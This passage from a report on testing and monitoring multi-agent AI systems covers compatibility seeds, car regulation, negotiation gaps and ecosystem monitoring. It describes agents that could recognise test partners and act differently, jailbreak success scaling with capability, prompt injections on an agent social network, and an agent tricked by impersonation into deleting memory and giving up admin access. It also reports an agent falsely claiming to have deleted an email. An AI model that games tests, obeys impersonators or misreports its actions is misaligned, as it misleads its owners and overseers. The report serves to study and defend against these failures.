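| {2, 5} | 2 | 2 and 5 |
| {1, 5} | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

Adding design 1 to seed {5} makes five designs future-proof, compared with two when design 2 is added instead. Design 1 works with fewer other designs, so including it settles which convention applies. Because the outcomes in this study record only whether there was a collision or a timeout, no sound test for seed {5} or {2, 5} can accept any robot. For seed {1, 5}, an ordinary pass-or-fail test accepts exactly the five future-proof designs.

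These figures come from 360 instances on three corridor maps, with four, five or six robots. "Compatible" means that a group passed those instances, so larger groups or other maps could reveal further conflicts. Li and colleagues accept that some of the results could change because the robots make some choices at random, but they expect the collisions between left-yielding and right-yielding designs to remain.

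### Applying the theory to language-model agents

The first study describes a car with two numbers, and the warehouse has 256 designs. An agent that reads and writes free text can behave in far more ways than anyone can list, and the definition of a future-proof agent refers to all of them. Li and colleagues assume a fixed agent space and note that new designs can remove agents from the future-proof set of a given seed but never add any. Suppose a new seller in the marketplace treats any reply to its quote as an order. It works with the reference agent because that agent's next message is always an order. But if it quotes a single price to the careful buyer, it will treat the buyer's question about tax as an order and ship the goods. The careful buyer is then no longer future-proof, even though it hasn't changed.

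The problem is worse if the space includes agents that recognise their partners. An agent that behaves well with the seed and with its own copies but cheats everyone else is still seed-compatible. Any agent that it can tell apart from these partners and harm is therefore not future-proof. For joint properties, very little beyond the seed itself might qualify as future-proof, though unilateral guarantees would still hold.

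Current models have some of the ability needed to recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can partly identify the model family they are talking to, most easily their own, and that knowing a partner's identity can change how they behave. A published seed would be easier to recognise, since developers could study it for as long as they liked. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only then. A regulator would have to expect some developers to do something similar, and perhaps some agents to do it without their developers intending it.

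The regulator can make the theory more applicable by restricting what agents can do. If a marketplace accepts orders only on a form with separate fields for the price and the tax, and blocks free-text replies, the hasty buyer and the terse seller can no longer misunderstand each other in this way. This makes the agent space more like the warehouse's. The marketplace must enforce the restriction, because a rule that agents only promise to follow would leave dishonest designs in the space.

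Random variation can also make a group of agents unacceptable when every pair is acceptable. Li and colleagues allow for randomness by counting every outcome whose likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold as possible. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and each pair of agents fails in 1 deal out of 2,000. Every pair is acceptable, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. If each pair makes one deal and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one deal fails is about 92%, so the group is unacceptable. The regulator could apply the threshold to each deal instead, but that would not cover failures that spread from one deal to others.

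Trying every arrangement is impossible, because the definition covers groups of any size. In the car study, examining neighbouring cars two at a time is enough. That shortcut does not work for the overloaded service described earlier, which failed only with large groups. Even with two seed agents and groups of at most six, 966 arrangements include the new agent. Showing with 95% confidence that each one fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure per arrangement, or nearly three million in total. A seed of ten agents raises the number of arrangements to about 838,000. So although a larger seed can make more agents future-proof, it also makes it much harder for a developer to show that its agent is one of them.

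The scheme has an advantage when products change. If all the products in a market are future-proof, a developer that updates one of them only has to test the new version against the seed, and the other developers don't have to do anything. But the developer making the update has to run this test before the update reaches users. Li and colleagues note that a single over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight. A deployer whose agent runs on another company's model may not know when the model has changed.

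Choosing the seed may be the hardest part. Li and colleagues leave both this choice and the design of practical tests as open problems. Large agent spaces usually have no formula for the future-proof set like the one for cars, and calculating which agents a sound test could accept is generally intractable. A regulator publishing a seed for purchasing agents today would have to choose it by judgement. Agents that passed would have evidence of compatibility with the seed, but no proof that they were safe with each other.

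### Common reference tests for cars

Car regulators already test products from competing manufacturers under common conditions. Li and colleagues cite the United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems as an existing form of coordination through a seed. These systems steer a car within its lane and control its speed. The rules have applied since January 2021, and the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

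One test has another car cut into the lane at a lower speed. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the distance divided by the closing speed v, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this is about 1.18 seconds, or 12 metres. The other car must keep its speed constant, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other car cuts in closer than this, the system may be unable to avoid a crash, but the system must not switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably.

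Unlike a fixed exam, the regulation lets the approval authority choose the speeds, distances and other values for each test. The authority can also add tests, and the requirements apply to every combination of conditions in which the system is designed to work. A manufacturer that tuned its system to one published set of values would therefore risk failing.

The listed tests are only a minimum, however, and testing only the mildest version would leave a gap in coverage like the one in the braking study. At 60 km/h, the system must keep at least 26.7 metres behind the car ahead. The test requires the leading car to brake at 6 m/s² or more. If it brakes at exactly 6 m/s², the follower has about 50 metres to stop. A car that needs 45 metres would pass, but it would hit a leader that braked at 10 m/s², which leaves only about 41 metres. That car would violate the regulation, which requires the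 system to cope with the leader's full braking performance, but the approval authority can discover this only by testing with a harder-braking leader.

The regulation also covers some effects on other road users. When a system changes lanes, it should normally not force an approaching car to brake harder than 3 m/s². After a disturbance, the system must try to limit *string instability*, in which each following car exaggerates the speed changes of the car ahead. If every car in a line amplified a dip in speed by 10%, a dip of 1 metre per second would grow to 6.7 metres per second after 20 cars. A test with one leader and one follower would show only a slight overreaction. The clause sets no numerical limit on amplification.

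Even the reference that regulators use to judge a system can be wrong. The regulation contains two models of a "competent and careful" human driver, which help to decide whether a crash was preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. A system held only to that model's standard could be less safe than the people it replaces.

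IEEE 2846-2022 instead sets out what automated cars should assume about other road users. According to an overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022), developers must consider limits on behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For a car following another, the main limit is how hard the car ahead might brake. These assumptions cover both human-driven and automated vehicles. The standard also describes ways to check whether a developer has taken them into account, but it sets no criteria for passing or failing a scenario. The scenarios its annex uses as "seeds" for generating test cases are templates for traffic situations, whereas the seeds of Li and colleagues are agents.

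Conforming cars may therefore still be incompatible. One developer could assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s². A companion guide published in 2024 covers how to choose and validate such values, but IEEE's working group states that following the guide does not guarantee that the overall system is safe either. Developers could rule out this conflict only by agreeing on one value and limiting their own cars' braking to it, as the future-proof condition requires.

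Regulation 157 also covers updates. Manufacturers must identify the relevant software version and report every modification of an approved vehicle type to the authority, which decides whether further tests or a new approval are necessary. The procedure is easier to apply to lane keeping than it would be to purchasing agents, because the system operates only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic, and because the authority can identify the manufacturer.

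Regulators rely less on common tests where the range of situations is wider. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. Manufacturers must still use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, but they must also have an audited safety management system and monitor performance after deployment. According to a report of the forum's March session posted on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these management systems, a documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

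## Testing today's agents against stronger partners that do not yet exist

A regulator can only choose a seed from agents that already exist, and every other test partner described so far has the same limit. A tester can hide partners from the developer or train them to attack, but cannot test against agents that will be built next year. If the procurement agent stays in service while suppliers move to better models, it will eventually negotiate with sellers more capable than any it faced in testing.

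An agent still in use months after its test can meet partners that did not exist when it was tested. The tester cannot use a clean record with the partners available during the test to set an upper limit on the agent's failure rate with these new partners. To say anything about the new partners, the tester needs either an assumption about how the failure rate changes with a partner's ability or a guarantee that holds at any level of ability.

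### How much partners improve while an agent is in use

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025, when the company's leading model was Claude Opus 4.5. Eight months later, Anthropic was publishing results for Mythos 5. On one task, which divided the relevant facts among four agents, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly more than twice as often as groups using any other Claude model in the test. A single task can't establish a general rate of progress, but this result shows that models in use at about the same time can differ widely.

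Agents often stay in use for longer than eight months. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models (scheduled them for withdrawal) around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that automated workflows using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date, about 13 months after the two models came out. An agent that starts with the best model available will therefore probably spend its last months interacting with partners that use better models.

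An agent built on a provider's hosted model can fall behind its partners only until the provider withdraws that model. If the deployer then switches to a newer model, the gap narrows, but the old test results describe an agent that is no longer in use. A model that runs on the deployer's own computers has no withdrawal date, so an agent built on it can stay in service for years.

### Negotiations between unequal agents

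For *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded on each person's behalf with a budget of $100. The agents negotiated and closed deals without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

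Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. To compare prices, Anthropic used 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising deals.

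The people with the weaker agent mostly seem not to have noticed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, though an average near the middle can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The survey is therefore no evidence that people noticed, though 28 people are too few to rule it out. Participants also saw the results of all four runs together, whereas a real customer would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

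Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid or on how likely their items were to sell. Their items did sell for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wider gaps between models, without any human principals. A buyer's agent with a budget bargained with a seller's agent that also knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles across 50 products and five budget levels. To estimate how much money is lost by using a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues selected 39 cases that all the compared pairings had completed. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself.

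| Weaker model | Price it got as seller, against the baseline | Price it paid as buyer, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.6% lower | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 6.9% lower | about 1% higher |

These differences are in price, and those in profit must be larger, since a seller with costs of 80 that gets 90 instead of 100 loses half its profit. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property sales probably dominate the figures. The models are also old.

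The study had no principals, so it couldn't measure whether the losing side noticed. As buyers, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model exceeded their budgets in about 6% and 12% of cases, which would have been hard to miss. It would have been easier to overlook a buyer's agent revealing a generous budget early and then accepting a price near it, above the product's list price.

Two studies suggest that the more capable agent usually wins a negotiation, but less reliably when the two models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within one company's range, the stronger model usually gained more. For example, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the joint gain from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. But across companies,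 Alibaba's highly capable top model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27% of the gain. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that some leading models consistently dominate weaker ones, but it attributes the results to strategies specific to each model. A tester who picks the partner with the highest general benchmark score may therefore not get the toughest negotiator.

### How attack success changes with the capability gap

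A bad price is usually recoverable, but it is more serious when one language model persuades another to produce harmful content it should refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examined this failure in more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets, allowing up to about 25 attempts per request.

To describe the results, they measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and converted the scores to log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. The *capability gap* is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Using the median slope and intercept across most of the targets, the relation is

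log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This gives a success rate of 31% when the two models are equally capable. If the attacker scores 73% and the target scores 50%, the gap is 1 and the attacker succeeds 72% of the time. Swapping the scores lowers the success rate to 7%.

The study has no data on attackers more capable than the leading commercial models, which is the case that matters most here. The best attacker scored about 62% on the benchmark, and every leading commercial target scored higher. All the results for attackers more capable than their targets therefore come from weaker targets. A curve fitted to one family of open models predicted the results for the commercial models well, but only for attackers weaker than the target.

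A large capability gap does not always lead to failure. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to intensive safety training. Part of this robustness may have come from the Llama 2 models' tendency to sometimes refuse even harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

### Substitutes for a stronger partner

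A tester can make up for a partner's limited ability by giving it more access, such as the agent's instructions, its spending limit or a copy to practise on. The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor player with this kind of access. This only works if the partner can use what it receives. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it early and accurately, but they didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. Before relying on extra access, a tester should check that the partner gets better results with it than without it.

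Testers can approximate a stronger partner by giving today's partner more attempts. If today's partner succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, the same chance as a stronger partner that succeeds half the time on its first try. But more attempts won't help if the attack requires a strategy that today's partner never produces.

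An experiment by Panfilov and colleagues helps separate these two cases. They kept the attacking model the same and changed the model that judged which of its attacks looked most promising. With a more capable judge, the top-ranked attack succeeded more often, but the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. Extra attempts can evidently make up for poor judgement in choosing among attacks, but they are less likely to make up for a limited ability to invent them.

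*Human experts* may have ideas that no present model has, and they did better than automated search in the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Using them in place of a future partner assumes that people are at least as good as that partner at whatever the attack requires. Panfilov and colleagues predict that this will become less true. They treated a human tester as an attacker with a fixed benchmark score of 89.8% and used their curve to forecast that the tester's success rate will fall steadily as targets improve. People may do better than this forecast because they learn from one attack to the next and use tactics that the study's automated attacks did not cover. But a person can't imitate a seller's agent that holds thousands of conversations at once and compares the replies.

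The tester can weaken the tested agent instead of strengthening its partner, for example by giving the agent a smaller model or less time to reason. Today's best partner is then more capable than the weakened agent, as next year's partner may be more capable than the real one. In *Project Deal*, the Haiku agents can stand in for Opus, and the Opus agents for a model that doesn't exist yet. This method assumes that only the capability gap matters and that the weakened and full versions fail in similar ways.

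Weak agents also make mistakes that a stronger partner does not cause. In the experiments by Liang and Xu, agents built on the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the most capable. The tester should therefore also run the weakened agent with an equally weak partner and measure how much the failure rate rises when the partner improves. Weakening an agent by giving it a smaller model can also accidentally remove a safeguard, if that model has had less safety training.

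### Extrapolating from weaker partners

The tester can also run the agent with a series of partners of increasing ability, fit a curve to the failure rates and extend it beyond the strongest partner available. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the tests give

log-odds of failure = −2 + 1.5 × gap

where the gap is the partner's ability minus the agent's. The agent fails in 12% of runs with an equally capable partner, 38% at a gap of 1 and 73% at a gap of 2.

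However, the slope is only an estimate. If the data fit any slope between 1 and 2 about equally well, the forecast failure rate at a gap of 2 ranges from 50% to 88%, even if we know the failure rate at equal capability exactly. The uncertainty matters more for a well-guarded agent that rarely fails today. The table also includes such an agent, with −7 in place of −2 in the formula.

| Agent | Gap | Failure rate, slope 1 | Failure rate, slope 1.5 | Failure rate, slope 2 |
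|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded (−2) | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Weakly guarded (−2) | 1 | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Weakly guarded (−2) | 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Well guarded (−7) | 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Well guarded (−7) | 2 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Well guarded (−7) | 3 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% |

At a gap of 3, the highest forecast for the well-guarded agent is 15 times the lowest. In log-odds, the distance between the steepest and shallowest lines grows in proportion to the gap, so the forecast is least certain for the strongest partners, which the tester most wants to know about.

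A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the forecast, because a partner that discovers a new kind of attack could raise the failure rate suddenly. Panfilov and colleagues found that more effective attack methods shifted their curve and made it steeper. The tester can check the forecasting method by leaving out the strongest available partner, predicting its result from the others and comparing the prediction with the actual result. An accurate prediction would be modest evidence that the method works for partners one step stronger than those available, and much weaker evidence that it works beyond that.

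Benchmark scores can also fail to distinguish between strong models. A model that scores 98% is 1.7 higher in log-odds than one that scores 90%, but if 2% of the benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would also score about 98%. The tester would then need a harder benchmark, preferably one that measures skills the partner would use against the agent. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. They suggest that persuasiveness may be the reason, but a correlation across a couple of dozen models can't establish that.

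### Guarantees that do not depend on the partner's ability

A unilateral property also holds with partners that don't exist yet, so forecasting their abilities might seem unnecessary. If the payment system enforces a limit of $10,000 per purchase, the procurement agent doesn't have permission to exceed it, and no partner can change that by persuading the agent.

This is the best protection against stronger partners, and it requires no extrapolation. However, the guarantee covers only what the payment system enforces. A seller's agent can still charge $9,900 for a server worth $6,000, and a more capable one will probably do so more often. In *Project Deal*, participants with Haiku got worse prices in deals that broke no rule. The limit caps only the loss on each purchase, so the company also needs a cap on total spending to stop a seller from overcharging it repeatedly. Liang and Xu recommend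 that weaker models, at least, have an automatic check that rejects any contract with a negative profit. Such a check blocks many bad deals, but it depends on correct figures, and a seller can misstate what it will deliver.

A manager can also raise the limit, and a capable partner may give the procurement agent a convincing reason to ask for an exception in good faith. Suppose the manager wrongly approves one bad request in 200. If the manager's decisions are independent, a partner that can prompt 140 such requests has about an even chance of getting one approved. A more persuasive partner would need fewer. The deployer can limit the number of requests and show the manager the supplier's records instead of the agent's summary. The test should include the manager, or at least people doing the manager's job, because the guarantee depends on their judgement.

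The software that enforces the limit may have flaws, and stronger models are better at finding them. Anthropic had groups of 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 and the group running Opus 4.8 found 41, although the two groups may have used different amounts of computing. In a separate search, Mythos Preview agents working independently found 21 vulnerabilities, including nine that the Mythos Preview group had missed. An audit with today's best model can therefore miss flaws that another search would find. A partner may also learn about a flaw from other agents, as happened in the incident the Cooperative AI Foundation described.

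Even so, moving a safeguard out of the model makes the problem easier. A payment limit can be a few lines of code, which engineers can inspect and sometimes prove correct. They can't inspect every conversation a language model might have. The deployer can also fix a flaw in the payment system without changing the agent.

### Certificates that expire

Test results for the remaining properties, which depend on ability, should expire. A certificate could list the agent's version, its permissions and the strongest partners in the test, and lapse after a fixed period or when any of these changes. Panfilov and colleagues similarly advise model providers to re-evaluate the robustness of deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. Open models matter particularly because anyone can run them, and the researchers removed the safety training from all 22 attacking models with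 a little further training.

The extrapolated curve can put a number on "substantially stronger". Suppose the deployer of the well-guarded agent accepts a failure rate of at most 1%. The forecast reaches 1% at a gap of 1.6 if the slope is 1.5, but at 1.2 if the slope is 2, so a cautious certificate would lapse at 1.2. If the best available partners widen the gap by 0.1 a month, again an invented figure, the certificate lasts 12 months instead of 16. More test data could narrow the range of slopes and justify a longer certificate, so the developer has a reason to pay for it.

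Deployers get more warning before an old model is withdrawn than before a stronger one is released. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model and recommends testing thoroughly with the replacement well before that date. But a new model can start negotiating for suppliers on the day it comes out. Some companies may also have private models that are stronger still, and since no public release would trigger a retest for those, the fixed end date serves as a fallback.

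Repeating every test after each release would be expensive, since several companies release new models each year. It would be cheaper to rerun a sample of the existing scenarios with the new model as the partner, and repeat the full test only if the results were clearly worse than the curve predicted. The new results would also improve the curve by replacing part of the extrapolation with a measurement. However, a new model may not use its full ability with the old instructions, so the tester should also give it time and attempts to find its own approach.

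When a certificate lapses, the deployer may be able to keep the agent running under tighter limits. A company that depends on its procurement agent could lower the spending limit to $1,000 and require a person to approve anything larger until the retest is complete. Purchases would be slower, and the approvals would bring back the risk that a persuasive seller gets a bad request past the manager.

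## Watching how agents behave towards each other after release

A retest needs up-to-date test partners, and the market in which the agent already works is a good place to find them. *Ecosystem monitoring* means observing, after release, how agents from many owners behave towards each other. Unlike any test before release, it can show which partners are present, how often an agent meets each kind, and how they adapt to that agent after dealing with it.

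### Changes in the mix and changes in the partners

In the earlier scoring example, the guarded buyer's agent had an expected score of 6.73, in thousands of dollars per deal, when 1% of sellers were malicious. Suppose monitoring shows that the mix is now 81% cooperative, 9% tough and 10% malicious. The developer can combine these frequencies with the old test results for the three kinds of seller:

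0.81 × 7 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.10 × (−2) = 5.92

This takes no new test runs, because each type of seller still behaves as it did in the test.

Now suppose the mix stays the same, but malicious sellers learn that the agent pays as soon as it receives a delivery notice. They start forging these notices, and the agent's result with them falls from −2 to −15. No weighting of the old results can give a score below −2, so the developer has to observe the changed sellers or recreate them in a test. A change in the mix alters the frequencies p(σ), while adaptation replaces a partner σ with a new one whose behaviour depends on π.

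Adaptation is also easy to overlook. The forged notices lower the expected score only from 6.73 to 6.60, and malicious sellers still make up 1% of all sellers, so the developer has to track the results for each seller type separately. To tell whether the sellers have adapted to this agent or just become better at fraud, somebody also has to compare the agent's losses with those of other buyers' agents. A marketplace can make that comparison, but a single deployer usually can't.

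*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes people adapting to an agent in this way. A researcher took the display name of the agent's owner on the chat service Discord. The agent checked the account's permanent user ID and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, and it accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before somebody found this route, so the agent would have passed a test that included only the early attempts.

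### Four ways of observing agents

Researchers have used several methods to observe agents outside ordinary tests. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) uses posts collected from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, surveys published tools. The research project AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together for weeks. Shapira and colleagues ran a live trial on servers they controlled.

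| Method | Period | Sample | What it can observe | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping a public platform (Moltbook) | 28–31 January 2026 | 19,802 posts, 2,812 comments | What accounts post in public | How many agents read or obeyed a post |
| Survey of published tools (MCP) | November 2024 to February 2026 | 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers | What agents could do | How many agents use a tool, and with which partners |
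| Long-running experiment (AI Village) | Since 2025 | 4 agents at first, later 27 | How a group develops over weeks | Independent repetitions and a comparison group |
| Staged live trial | Two weeks in early 2026 | 6 agents, 20 researchers | Messages and their effects on real systems | The number of attempts |

In a scraped sample of posts, Riegler and Gautam found 506 (2.6%) with instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. A typical one contained hidden text asking agents to upvote the post and follow an account. But testers need to know what share of partners are hostile, and the share of hostile posts is a poor substitute. One account wrote 60 of the 506. If no other account wrote more, anywhere from 9 to 447 accounts could have written them, or 0.1% to 5% of the 8,827 accounts that posted.

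The study also doesn't count how many agents followed the instructions. The Moltbook data therefore can't establish that agents are naive and obedient, as Gautam describes them in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from the laboratory where both researchers work. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent decoded a similar hidden instruction and refused to spread it. It also resisted more than 14 variations on a false claim of authority. These refusals don't show that most agents would resist, but they are a good reason not to assume that all 506 attempts succeeded.

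Even the number of agents on Moltbook is uncertain. The platform reported about 1.5 million, but SecurityWeek reports that the security company Wiz traced them to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Some accounts weren't agents. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), a human researcher describes joining the network disguised as a bot.

Later samples from the same platform give very different rates. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a student paper by Keane (2026), reports that 10.07% of 137,014 items contained injected instructions, compared with 18.85% in an earlier sample of 47,735. Keane attributes the difference to the sampling period and one very active agent. However, the earlier sample's 4,209 injections are 8.8% of 47,735 items, so the 18.85% figure must use a smaller total. *No Agent's Land* examined 228,684 posts over 17 days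 and classified 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious, which is a much broader category. Depending on the study, a developer could estimate the share of hostile content at 3%, 10% or 18%, but none of these figures measures the share of hostile partners.

*Surveying tools.* Stein's survey covers what agents can do rather than how they behave. Tools that change something, such as a file or an account balance, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This kind of data gives testers useful advance notice. An unofficial Google Calendar tool, for example, appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. Given the growth in payment tools, a tester might now add sellers that can issue refunds or move money themselves.

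The downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about 20%, to download data. A download records an installation, after which an agent may call the tool thousands of times or never. The data also leave out remotely hosted servers, and Stein cautions that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. By the end of the period, about half of downloads were of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. An observer can't tell what an agent does with a tool like that just from knowing which tool it is.

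The AI Village is a long-running experiment in which agents have their own computers, a group chat and email. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it began with four agents running for two hours a day and grew to 27 running for eight hours a day. Their goals last one to three weeks, long enough for habits to spread. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that a newly added model, Kimi K2.6, soon joined the others in spamming message boards and then waiting. If Kimi K2.6 learned this from the group, an agent's behaviour can change after release because of the agents it interacts with, even if they do not adapt to it.

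One newcomer isn't enough evidence, since Kimi might have done the same in any group. AI Digest says the Village can't isolate causes the way a laboratory experiment can. Adding the same model to several groups with different habits would be a better test. The Village is also less informative about how strangers with opposing interests would behave, because its agents usually share a goal and have a single operator. Outsiders can study the data, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for doing so.

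In staged trials, Shapira and colleagues could compare what agents claimed with what had happened on the agents' systems. One agent reported deleting a confidential email, but its owner still found the message in the mailbox. Somebody scraping the agent's public posts would have seen only its claim. In another case, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, but they had no instruction that would have ended the exchange.

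The trial produced eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which they withstood the attack. These counts can't be read as a failure rate of 11 in 16, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that vulnerabilities existed and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Eleven failures would be 11% of 100 attempts, but about 1% of 1,000.

### Identifiers, logs, incident reports and population measures

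A marketplace could collect the frequencies missing from the trial and the outcomes missing from the scraped posts, but it would need better records than most agents now produce.

To count partners, a monitor has to recognise an agent when it reappears. An *agent identifier* should therefore stay the same across platforms and lead to the responsible deployer and the agent's current version. Deployers have this information, and each marketplace holds identifiers for its own members. Signed A2A cards and Discord's permanent user IDs are partial solutions, but an ID from one platform is of little use on another. The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports that the initiative has supported a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and that the International Telecommunication Union has begun work on standards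 for agents.

Identifiers also have to be hard to obtain in bulk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can cheaply create many agents and deny owning them. A marketplace could tie each identifier to a registered company or a verified bank account, though this would exclude some legitimate small sellers.

When a deal between two companies goes wrong, each usually has only half of the evidence. In the earlier example of the misunderstood price, the buyer's log would show $9,000 as the full price, the seller's would show $9,000 before tax, and each would look correct on its own. Both sides know an A2A task's identifier, so an investigator could use it to match the two logs if both companies have kept them and are willing to share them. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging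 agents' actions, but no shared log appears to be in general use between unrelated companies. Records should also come from payment systems and mail servers, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as in the example of the undeleted email.

Gabriel and colleagues also call for industry-wide incident reporting. Companies have some legal duties to report, but they mostly decide what to publish. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, wrote in August that he had created a tag to keep track of accidental cyberattacks by AI models. Incident reports are useful for finding new test partners, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand deals or ten million, and companies rarely publish the total.

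Some patterns appear only in the whole population. In an *interaction graph*, each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents that deal with each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose monitoring such graphs because they think general intelligence could first arise in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They would look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information, and measure whether groups regularly solve tasks that no member can solve alone. Since general intelligence could arise gradually, they suggest tracking trends as well as setting thresholds. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on their work by proposing a monitoring module that would analyse the full network.

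A safety tester can also use the same graph for more ordinary purposes, such as looking for cartels. If ten sellers' dealings with each other grow from 20% to 80% of all their dealings, they may have formed a cartel or become an efficient supply chain. The tester could only tell which by reading their messages.

Graph analysis needs nearly complete data. Riegler and Gautam graphed who commented on whose posts, using only about 1.2% of the platform's comments. If those comments were a random sample, two agents that exchanged ten comments had an 11% chance of appearing connected. Three agents in which every pair exchanged ten comments had about a 1 in 670 chance of all appearing connected to each other. A platform's operator holds the full graph for that platform, and a payment company can see some of the links between platforms, but nobody holds the graph for the open internet.

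### Privacy, trade secrets and undeclared agents

The records that make monitoring useful can also do harm, because agents' messages contain their principals' private information and often other people's. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, one agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. A central collection of such messages would be a tempting target for attackers. The flaw that Wiz found in Moltbook's database exposed private messages between agents, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens.

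To limit the data collected, each company can keep its messages and send the monitor only coded identifiers, times, task types and results. The company would release the messages about a particular deal only after an incident. This greatly reduces what a thief could take, but it makes some failures harder to find. For example, the monitor would see that a purchase ended in a dispute, but not that the two agents had understood the price differently.

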